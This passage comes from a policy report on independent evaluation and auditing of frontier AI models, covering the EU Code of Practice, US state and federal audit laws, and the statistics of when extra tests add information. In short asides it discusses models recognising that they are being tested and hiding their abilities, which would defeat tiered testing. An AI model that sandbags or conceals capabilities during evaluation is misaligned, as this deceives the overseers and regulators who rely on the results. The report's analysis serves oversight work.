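Nobody in this example lies, and most of the people involved could defend what they did. The grading is probably the most damaging failure, because everyone later in the process relies on the score. It is also easy to fix by having two people with no stake in the launch grade the 30 answers without seeing each other's marks. One of them could be an outside evaluator.

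The developer could also make the decision depend less on the grader's independence. The 2011 bank guidance recommends "informed conservatism", which means leaning towards the more cautious estimate to allow for uncertainty. The developer's policy could require stronger safeguards unless the whole confidence interval is below 50%. With 200 tasks, a model would then have to score about 43% or less to avoid them, so both the engineer's 46% and the outside grader's 51% would trigger the safeguards.

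This rule would sometimes require safeguards for a model that didn't need them. A developer could make this less frequent by testing the model on more tasks, which would narrow the interval. The rule also wouldn't help with the first problem in the example, since a rushed test can produce a low score with a narrow interval.

### Is internal review enough?

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how self-checking has gone in other industries. They don't think publishing more information would solve the problem, because many of the important details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret. Someone outside the company therefore has to examine those details on the public's behalf. They also want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, not just confirm that the company did well on the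 ones it picked.

An internal team can also choose tough criteria, but if it finds a serious problem and managers overrule it, outsiders may never learn of it. In the example, the reviewer who asked for the regrading could complain to the board or resign, while an outside auditor with publication rights could report that the developer had declined the request.

The case for internal review is mostly practical, because an internal team has more time with a model than most outsiders get and can challenge a decision before it becomes hard to reverse. Greg Kirczenow, who directs AI model risk management at the Royal Bank of Canada, told the bank's research institute, RBC Borealis, that independent challenge is meant to provide checks against cognitive bias. He thinks having another group of experts check the work is often the best tool available, and that it becomes more valuable as models become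 more complex. A colleague from another team can provide much of this benefit, because an honest mistake is easier to spot for someone who didn't make it, but is less help when the problem is that everyone in the company wants the model to launch.

Internal review can also make an outside audit cheaper and better. An auditor who has detailed test records and a list of objections can concentrate on the disputed results. The auditor could also check whether internal review works, much as a bank's internal auditors check its validators. Suppose a company's reviewers raised 40 objections in a year and none changed a test, a safeguard or a release date. The auditor would need to read the objections, since they might all have been minor. If several were serious, the internal reviewers lacked influence, even if they were independent.

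## What do laws and official codes require?

AI companies can rewrite their risk frameworks at any time, and most frameworks let the company decide when it needs an outside reviewer. Laws and official codes take away some of that discretion. The European Union has the most detailed rules on outside evaluation, although they are in a code that companies sign voluntarily. Illinois is the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire auditors. No federal law requires this yet, and the White House Accord is only a pledge.

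Under most of these rules, the developer still chooses its own reviewer. The rules differ more in what counts as independent, and small differences in wording could allow quite different reviewers to qualify.

### Who counts as independent under the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These companies have to evaluate their models and reduce the serious risks they find. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

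Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company to have independent external evaluators test a model before release, in addition to running its own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security. Those who need to see commercial secrets must also agree to protect them.

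None of these qualifications concerns money, but the Code's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also be free from the company's control when reaching conclusions, and the definition mentions contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to ensure this. This definition is easy to overlook. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares companies' use of outside testers, describes the evaluators the Code requires in terms of expertise, security and confidentiality.

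The definition leaves a lot of room for argument. Dependence is narrower than conflict of interest. A large testing firm whose lead evaluator owns $20,000 of shares in the developer doesn't depend on the developer, but the shares are still a conflict. The Code also doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer. A firm that gets 40% of its income from the developer would probably fail the test, while one that gets 12% could argue that it passes. An evaluator that depends on the developer's main competitor also seems to qualify as independent.

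"Operational dependence" is harder to interpret. It probably means something like relying on the developer's staff or facilities, in which case embedded evaluators who use the company's laptops and offices might have to explain how they are independent. It probably doesn't include needing the developer to provide an unreleased model for testing, as METR does, because then no evaluator would qualify.

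### When a company can skip outside evaluation

A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

Appendix 2 of the Code explains how to compare a model with a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. On benchmarks of general ability and of abilities related to that harm, the new model must not outscore the reference model by more than a negligible margin. The company also must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

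Suppose a developer releases a small, cheap version of its main model. If the small version scores lower than the main model on everything and meets the other conditions, the developer doesn't need an outside evaluation. If it scores lower on general ability but clearly higher on virology, the developer needs an outside evaluation of the biological risk.

This exemption is sensible, because evaluators are scarce and testing every minor release would waste their time. But the developer makes the comparison itself, using what the Code calls "light-weight" benchmarks. The reference model may never have had an outside evaluation, because any model on the market before the Code came out can qualify, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This loophole matters less each year, since fewer new models are as weak as those from mid-2025.

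A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows it is more dangerous than the company thought. The company then has six months to find another reference model or carry out the assessments it skipped. The Code doesn't require the company to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

The exemption for a failed search is easier to abuse. The company has to start looking early, and the Code's example of sufficient effort is a public call open for 20 business days. The Code doesn't set a minimum fee or rule out harsh contract terms, so a company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that it had found nobody. If the search fails, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It might delay the release for this reason, but it could also mention the uncertainty and release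 the model anyway.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, provides some check on this through the report each company must send it on the model. The report must justify any decision not to use an outside evaluator. If the company did use one, the report must explain its choice of evaluator and include any available report from the evaluator.

### Access, time and test data

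Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should get access to the model's internal activations, its raw reasoning, the probabilities behind its answers, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information about training data and earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineering help to find bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

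Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what this means in practice. The list is fairly specific, but they are right that the company can decide which items on it are appropriate. The glossary limits this discretion a little by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A company therefore violates the Code if it refuses access to a model's internals just because granting it would be inconvenient.

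The Code suggests allowing 20 business days for testing. If a company finished its model before opening a 20-business-day public call for evaluators, the call and the testing would together take eight weeks before release. Companies can avoid most of this delay by appointing evaluators before training ends.

Under the Code, companies also may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions, or the model's answers to them, without the evaluator's express permission. This rule is stronger than OpenAI's offer not to retain data "where needed", but it is no easier to verify.

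Evaluators who study a model after its release get an important protection that Appendix 3.5 doesn't give to those who test it beforehand. A separate measure requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to released models. Companies may not retaliate against these evaluators over their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, and companies can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. This protection would be even more valuable before release, when criticism could still affect the decision to release the model.

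### What industry objected to

Technology companies opposed compulsory outside evaluation while the experts were drafting the Code. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that includes Google, Amazon and Meta, criticised its external risk assessments as burdensome. The objection had some legal basis. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their models, but its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", which seems to let companies choose either.

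The final Code kept outside evaluation but narrowed it. The third draft called for independent assessments of systemic risk, which included model evaluations, but Appendix 3.5 of the final Code requires only the model evaluations. An evaluator could therefore report that a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus without being asked whether the company's safeguards and its case for release are good enough. The drafting chairs wrote that they had made "difficult trade-offs" and faced legal constraints, but they didn't link either to this change.

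### Stricter rules elsewhere in the AI Act

The AI Act sets stricter independence rules for notified bodies, the organisations that certify products before sale. These bodies check some high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices and some systems that identify people by their faces. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, may assess their own products.

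A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body may not offer consulting that might compromise its judgement. The rule on competitors addresses a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1.

National authorities approve and monitor notified bodies, but the provider usually chooses one and pays it. For certain biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body instead.

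Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether a company complies with the Act when its documents don't show this. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and they must be independent of every AI provider, not just the one under investigation. The Commission can also request access to the model and its source code, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

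These powers took effect in August 2026. They avoid the problem of developers choosing their own reviewers, but the Commission needs skilled people to use them. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit as aggressively as the UK AI Security Institute.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act does the same from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Both laws require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess these risks and their safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that companies describe their own policies and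 that neither law requires an audit. The laws also don't define an independent evaluator. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

The two laws still require developers to summarise how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, so a developer that used none can't easily hide it. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, New York can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. So if a developer's framework promises outside testing before every major release, the state can enforce that promise, though this also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

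Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the third state to regulate frontier developers in this way and the first to mandate independent audits. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety.

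Under Illinois's frontier AI law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law includes these terms.

The Illinois test and the EU's test have opposite weaknesses. Illinois's rule against financial interests would stop an audit firm from owning even a few of the developer's shares, which the EU's rule against dependence might allow. But Illinois lets the developer pay for the audit and doesn't limit how much of the auditor's income can come from the developer, so a firm that gets 40% of its income from the developer could probably still do the audit. The Illinois law is also unclear about whether individual auditors can own shares in the developer. The audit report has to list the conflicts of interest of everyone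 who worked on it, which suggests that disclosure may be enough. A good law would prohibit both financial dependence and financial interests, and would apply to individual auditors as well as firms.

The audit is also limited in scope. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit checks whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could report that a company followed a weak framework perfectly without testing a model.

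The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier stage than the signed law, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read documents on site and may restrict their note-taking. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The lead auditor must sign the report, as financial auditors do.

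New York may soon have stricter rules than Illinois. In late October 2026, two state legislators introduced a second RAISE Act, which would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have no public products. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) quotes a supporter, Ben Snyder of the campaign group Encode AI, who wants examiners skilled enough that companies can't "run circles around them". He complained that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had limited information and only a few days.

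The bill would also let a state office limit the computing power that developers use for training, so examiners' findings could have serious consequences. Separately, *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that New York plans to have a state research centre test AI models. Developers would then no longer choose their evaluator.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its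 sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill has two levels of outside review. Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million, would need an annual audit. The rules on auditors are almost the same as in Illinois. Very large developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also need a federally licensed independent verification organisation.

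The verifier would have a broader job than the auditor. It would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the finished report before the government saw it. The verifier would have to describe any material limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

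These powers are much stronger than those METR has at Anthropic, but the developer would still choose and hire the verifier, and the bill doesn't stop the developer from switching to a more lenient one.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry", not just from the developer it reviews. Taken literally, this would disqualify any verifier as soon as a developer paid it. The bill leaves the details to regulations, which the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write. These would have to address conflicts of interest among verifiers' staff and leaders, and require verifiers to report where their money comes from. They would also determine whether Apollo could be a verifier while selling software to AI companies, and whether METR could be one while accepting free tokens.

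Verifiers would also apply an odd standard, under which a model's safeguards are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it might pass if the developer could show that it was likely to bring $10 billion in benefits. Experts in biological weapons or hacking have no special skill at estimating economic benefits, and the developer would have a strong incentive to give a high estimate. A fixed limit on risk would suit the verifiers' expertise better.

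Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries that their wilful misconduct caused. Small organisations might refuse the work without this protection, because no insurer could cover a loss of that size. But immunity removes one reason for verifiers to be careful, so their care would depend largely on the threat of losing their licence. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings. If it did so often enough, these might work like the backchecks in Gujarat.

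The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, it could displace the Illinois audits before the first one happened, although federal audits would begin about a year later.

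OpenAI supports the bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports. A developer has obvious reasons to prefer one federal law, under which it hires its own verifier, to a different law in every state, though OpenAI's support doesn't show that the bill is weak.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who picks the reviewer | What independence means |
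|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Applies to companies that signed | The developer | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer |
| EU notified bodies | Part of the AI Act | Usually the provider, from approved bodies | No ties to the provider, its competitors or others with an economic interest |
| EU Commission experts | Power available since August 2026 | The Commission | Independent of all AI providers |
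| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer, if it uses one | Not defined |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer, if it uses one | Not defined |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | The developer | No financial interest in either direction; pay not tied to results |
| FRONTIER Act, verifiers | Bill in the House | The developer, from licensed organisations | Independent of the AI industry, with details left to regulation |

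### What happened in New York City

None of these frontier AI laws has yet led to a compulsory audit, but New York City's Local Law 144 has led to audits of a simpler kind of AI since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias in the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

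The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. The auditor works out what share of each sex and ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 60% of men and 42% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.70. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio but doesn't require it to stop using the tool.

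The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone who can exercise "objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, at any time during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rules are better than AEF-1's employment question in one way, because the ban on auditing a tool you helped to build never expires. But someone who left the vendor last week could do the audit if they had worked only on a different product. The employer or vendor also chooses and pays the auditor.

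Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents that 391 employers should have posted if the law applied to them. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that hasn't published an audit might have no such tool, might think its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which of these is true.

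Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with bad results could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it. Publishing a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500, so an employer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that not publishing would cost less.

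For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies thought they were exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, even though the city had defined the term.

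The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls didn't reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

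Complaints were unlikely to work well here because a rejected candidate usually can't tell that a tool made the decision, let alone whether anyone audited it. The public would have the same difficulty with an AI developer's internal models.

The frontier laws avoid some of the city's mistakes. Illinois uses revenue and computing power to determine which companies its law covers, which leaves less room for argument than the city's phrase "substantially assists". The law is likely to cover only a few companies, so a missing audit would be obvious. But a threshold based on computing power can become outdated, because better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the act's threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it.

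It will be harder for Illinois to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The comptroller showed that the city's checks were poor by reviewing the same companies again. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general would do that checking, but the engrossed bill entitled them to see the audit report only with the developer's redactions.

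## When does another test add useful information?

The laws and codes that call for outside evaluation mostly don't specify what a new test should add to the ones a developer has already run. Another test costs money, occupies scarce specialists and may delay a release, so someone should learn something new from it. A test's informational value is how much its user learns from it about the risk it is meant to assess. That depends partly on what the user already knows, so repeating a test that was very informative last month may add almost no information today.

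### Two negative results

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of the models that lack it.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 20 of them. It would correctly clear 810 of the 900 harmless ones. In total, 830 models would get a negative result and 20 of those would be dangerous, so one negative result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 2.4%.

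If a second test is conditionally independent of the first, it is no more likely to miss the dangerous models that the first test missed than to miss other dangerous models. It would then catch 16 of the remaining 20 dangerous models and clear 729 of the 810 harmless ones, so a model with two negative results would have about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. But if the second test has the same blind spots as the first and gives the same result on every model, the chance stays at 2.4%.

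| What the second test does | Models with two negative results | Dangerous ones among them | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same result as the first on every model | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Catches 40% of the dangerous models that the first missed | 741 | 12 | 1.6% |
| Catches 80% of them, as an independent test would | 733 | 4 | 0.5% |

If the developer's policy requires the chance that a model is dangerous to be below 1% before release, only the independent test can change the decision. To change it, a second test must catch at least 13 of the 20 dangerous models that the first one missed.

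Whether another test is useful depends as much on the limit as on the test. With a limit of 0.1%, the developer would need four independent negative results. With a limit of 5%, one negative result would allow the release, and a second test would change the decision only if it came back positive, which would raise the chance of danger to about 16%. Most positive results at this stage would still be false alarms, so the developer would need to investigate before drawing a conclusion.

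In practice nobody knows these percentages. To measure how often a test catches a dangerous capability, researchers need models already known to have it. Independence is even harder to establish, because two tests with different questions can fail for the same reason. For example, a model may recognise both as tests, and both could then miss the same behaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* warns that a model may notice it is being tested without saying so.

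### What a second evaluator adds

An outside evaluator who runs the developer's tools and questions on the same model will usually get the same result. Repeating the test can still be valuable, but mostly because it makes the result more credible.

Suppose a sceptical reader of the first test's result thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer would have announced a negative result whatever the test showed. The announcement then lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of danger only to about 5%. If a trusted evaluator repeats the test and also gets a negative result, that estimate can fall to 2.4%. The developer learns nothing from the repeat, because it knows its own report was honest. Neither can get below 2.4% with this test, because it misses too many dangerous models.

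When the public distrusts a company, it is reasonable for the company to pay an outside group to repeat its test and make the result more credible. The company shouldn't present the two results as if they came from different tests. Repeating the test can also reveal a mistake in the original setup, so it is more informative when the first run was rushed.

Evaluators add more information when they bring something the developer doesn't have, such as their own questions, another method or knowledge of a particular risk. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes Anthropic as saying it hired Apollo Research to look for sabotage in an early version of Claude 4 in order to "reduce the risk of blind spots in our own assessment". That is the right reason to hire a second evaluator, but Apollo could only reduce that risk by testing differently from Anthropic.

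A simple way to make a test different from the developer's own is to use questions the developer has never seen. The same international network, also known as the AAIMES Network, thinks impartial third parties are well placed to hold such questions. Epoch AI already does this with part of FrontierMath. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that NIST started in August 2026 to test models on blind data. The programme begins with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, so it won't yet help assess risks from weapons or hacking.

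A new evaluator can also make results harder to compare. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted for a recruitment firm. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of recordings differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's total improvement over five months (0.53). When the stricter reviewer joined, the agent's raw scores stopped rising even though its performance was still improving. The researchers could correct for this only because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. An organisation that changes evaluators should likewise have the old and new ones test at least one model in common.

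### Suitable, necessary and balanced

The example so far has not included the cost of a test. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, propose a way for regulators to weigh cost against information when deciding which tests to require. Many of them work for the EU's AI Office, although the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) says that their paper doesn't commit the office to anything.

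Their starting point is proportionality, a principle of EU law under which a public measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues give four criteria for judging this:

- A realistic test resembles the conditions in which the harm would happen. A test of hacking, for example, should include incomplete information and messy systems.
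- A sensitive test can detect meaningful differences in performance. It can't do this if every model gets nearly full marks or nearly zero.
- A specific test is closely tied to the risk. A general biology exam says little about whether a model could help someone to make a weapon.
- A rigorous test meets the standards of measurement science, so that it measures what it claims to and gives consistent results.

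These are matters of degree, and a test can be strong on one and weak on another. Experts would have to decide how much of each is enough in each case.

A test is necessary if no less burdensome test would be at least as informative. Burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to build and run the test. It also includes intrusion, such as needing access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupting a service people are using.

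An evaluation is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its value. The balance depends on how dangerous the model seems, how certain that estimate is, and how large the company is. Mougan and colleagues would also consider whether the company caused its own constraints. For example, a developer that announced a launch date before looking for evaluators would have a weak case for a shorter test.

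They plot tests on a graph with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each method of testing is a curve, because an evaluator can run it with more or fewer questions or give the model better tools. Some points on these curves are wasteful, because another test would provide as much information with less burden. The remaining points form the burden-effectiveness frontier. Every test on the frontier is necessary, in the sense that no less burdensome test is as effective, and the regulator has to pick one.

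This example uses invented figures and, for simplicity, a single number for informational value. The regulator considers a test suitable only if it catches at least half of dangerous models.

| Test | Cost | Dangerous models caught | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | $2,000 | 30% | Unsuitable |
| Guided exercises | $10,000 | 60% | On the frontier |
| Interviews by experts | $50,000 | 55% | Unnecessary, since the exercises catch more for less |
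| Realistic tasks | $60,000 | 80% | On the frontier |
| Realistic tasks with a much larger budget | $900,000 | 82% | On the frontier, but perhaps not balanced |

The last test costs $840,000 and adds two percentage points to the chance of catching the model if it is dangerous. If there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the test adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that it is both dangerous and caught. The test is then worth its cost if missing a dangerous model would do more than $420 million of damage. A model that helped to cause a pandemic could do more damage than that, though most software could not.

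The definition of necessity compares tests one at a time, which is a weakness when an organisation already has some results. By that definition, the expert interviews in the table are unnecessary. But the interviews and the guided exercises together cost $60,000, the same as the realistic tasks. If the two tests miss dangerous models independently, together they catch 82%, as many as the $900,000 test, though with more false alarms. If the interviews catch only models that the exercises also catch, the pair catches just 60%. So the best second test may be one that looks mediocre alone. Regulators could fix this by comparing sets of tests, but they would need to know how often the tests catch the same dangerous models.

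### Starting with cheap tests

Mougan and colleagues recommend tiered testing, in which an evaluator begins with a cheap, unintrusive test, such as a multiple-choice test, and stops if the model clearly fails. The evaluator moves to more realistic and expensive tests if the result is unclear, if the model scores too high for the test to measure its ability, or if there are signs of higher risk. Testing continues until the evaluator is confident enough in the estimate of risk.

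An easy test works well at the start because failing it is more informative than passing it. Suppose 98% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones can do a set of simplified tasks. If 1,000 models each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, we would expect 452 to fail, only two of them dangerous. A model that fails would therefore have a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, which is already under the 1% limit, while one that passes would have an 18% chance. Testers could stop testing the 45% of models that failed and spend the rest of the budget on those that passed.

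This works only if the models perform the tasks as well as they can. If one dangerous model in ten refused the tasks or hid its ability, a model that failed would have about a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, and the evaluator could no longer stop testing at that point.

One way to check for this comes from digital product testing. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies that use AI models to screen out weak product ideas should also test a random sample of the rejected ideas on real users. A regulator could similarly order the full set of tests for a few models that failed the easy one.

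Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) also recommended tiers in a report for the European Commission, with the most rigorous and costly tests reserved for models that reach a set level of capability or that companies intend for high-risk uses. Two of the three also worked on the Mougan paper, so this isn't independent support for the idea. The EU code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one is based on similar reasoning.

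Tiered testing saves the most money on small and specialised models. The strongest models will pass almost any easy test, so their developers might as well start with the hard ones. Mougan and colleagues say that the precautionary principle in EU law gives considerable weight to testing until confidence is adequate, even when the next tier is expensive.

### Three hacking benchmarks compared

Mougan and colleagues demonstrate the method on one danger, that of someone using an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three benchmarks.

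| Benchmark | Realism | Burden | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Lowest, because the model is shown the code that contains planted flaws | Lowest, with a simple and self-contained setup | Screening out weak models |
| BountyBench | Higher, because it is closer to how security experts work and covers more of an attack | Higher, because evaluators must set up several systems and use more computing power | Seeing where in an attack a model fails |
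| CyberGym | High, because the model must find and exploit flaws from start to finish in a larger and more varied set of cases | Apparently the highest | A more certain estimate of the risk |

The paper concludes that each benchmark has versions on the frontier, because none of the three can match the others at every level of burden. A regulator might ask for HonestCyberEval first and require one of the others if there were signs of higher risk.

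The comparison is more an illustration than a finding, because it doesn't show how many dollars or hours each benchmark takes or estimate how often each would catch a dangerous model. The three benchmarks also share a general approach and leave out other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption, so running all three might add less than the table suggests.

One of the paper's authors, Vasilios Mavroudis, helped to create HonestCyberEval, as the paper's reference list shows. The paper describes that benchmark's lack of realism openly, so there is no obvious sign of bias. But a regulator following the example would require that benchmark first. The acknowledgements mention Mavroudis's funding and another author's shares in Irregular, a security company, but not Mavroudis's role in creating the benchmark, so readers have to notice the connection themselves.

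Mougan and colleagues leave three problems for further research. Nobody has determined how much information a test must provide to be suitable. There is also no agreed way to tell when two tests are equally effective, and the idea of necessity depends on that comparison. Finally, evaluators need ways to make tests cheaper or less intrusive without making them less informative. Even with better measurements, someone would still have to make a value judgement about how much burden a given amount of information justifies.

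Until researchers make progress on these problems, regulators can use the method to organise an argument but not to calculate an answer. European courts usually leave complex technical judgements to the regulator, so a developer may find it hard to win a challenge to a test it thinks is excessive.

### Results that would change a decision

An informative test can still be useless if nobody will act on it. Zhang and Esposito prove a version of this in a simple economic model of a company that evaluates its AI agent and repairs the faults it finds. Evaluation has no value, and the company loses the money it spends on it, if the company can't repair anything, if it has already committed to a repair schedule, or if the best repair would be the same whatever the evaluation found.

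The company in the study received new evaluation findings about every two weeks from March to August 2026, but changed the agent that candidates used only three times. None of the engineers' notes on their changes mentioned an evaluation finding, so the company would have trouble proving that its evaluations had affected anything. The engineers may still have used the findings, since engineers often don't write down why they changed something.

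Repeating a test can be worthwhile when the system may have changed. The interviewing agent's reliability shifted even between recorded updates, perhaps because the supplier changed the underlying model without changing its name, or because different people were applying for jobs. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation, the company couldn't have told whether a change as large as its biggest update had happened. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from one to 21 weeks, and applies only to this agent. A developer could make the same calculation for its own products.

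Chou and colleagues, who include data scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Netflix, argue that every evaluation should have a clear role in a decision, though not necessarily a decision about release. For example, a test of one kind of programming error can help engineers fix it, even if the error is too minor to delay a launch. But each new evaluation makes the overall results harder to interpret, so a company can end up with hundreds of scores and no clear idea of which ones matter.

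They disagreed about how to control the number of evaluations. Some wanted better infrastructure for running and inspecting many evaluations, while others wanted to measure how each one relates to long-term goals such as keeping customers and earning revenue. The second approach makes sense for product features but would be a poor way to judge safety tests, because a model's ability to help terrorists wouldn't affect revenue until after an attack.

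A company's argument that its model is safe enough usually rests on many claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that the team list which of these claims it could remove without changing the decision. A company could apply the same idea before commissioning a test by writing down what it would do after each plausible result. If it would release the model in every case, the test would not affect the release decision.

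The company might still have a good reason to run it. The result could help researchers compare models later or help customers decide how to use this one. But the company should then budget for the test as research or product information, and shouldn't cite it as evidence that the release was safe.

### Official advice

Government bodies have started to give similar advice, all of it voluntary. The Playbook for NIST's risk management framework suggests starting with the most significant risks. It also advises organisations to "document metric selection criteria and include considered but unused metrics", and to record which risks they won't measure and why.

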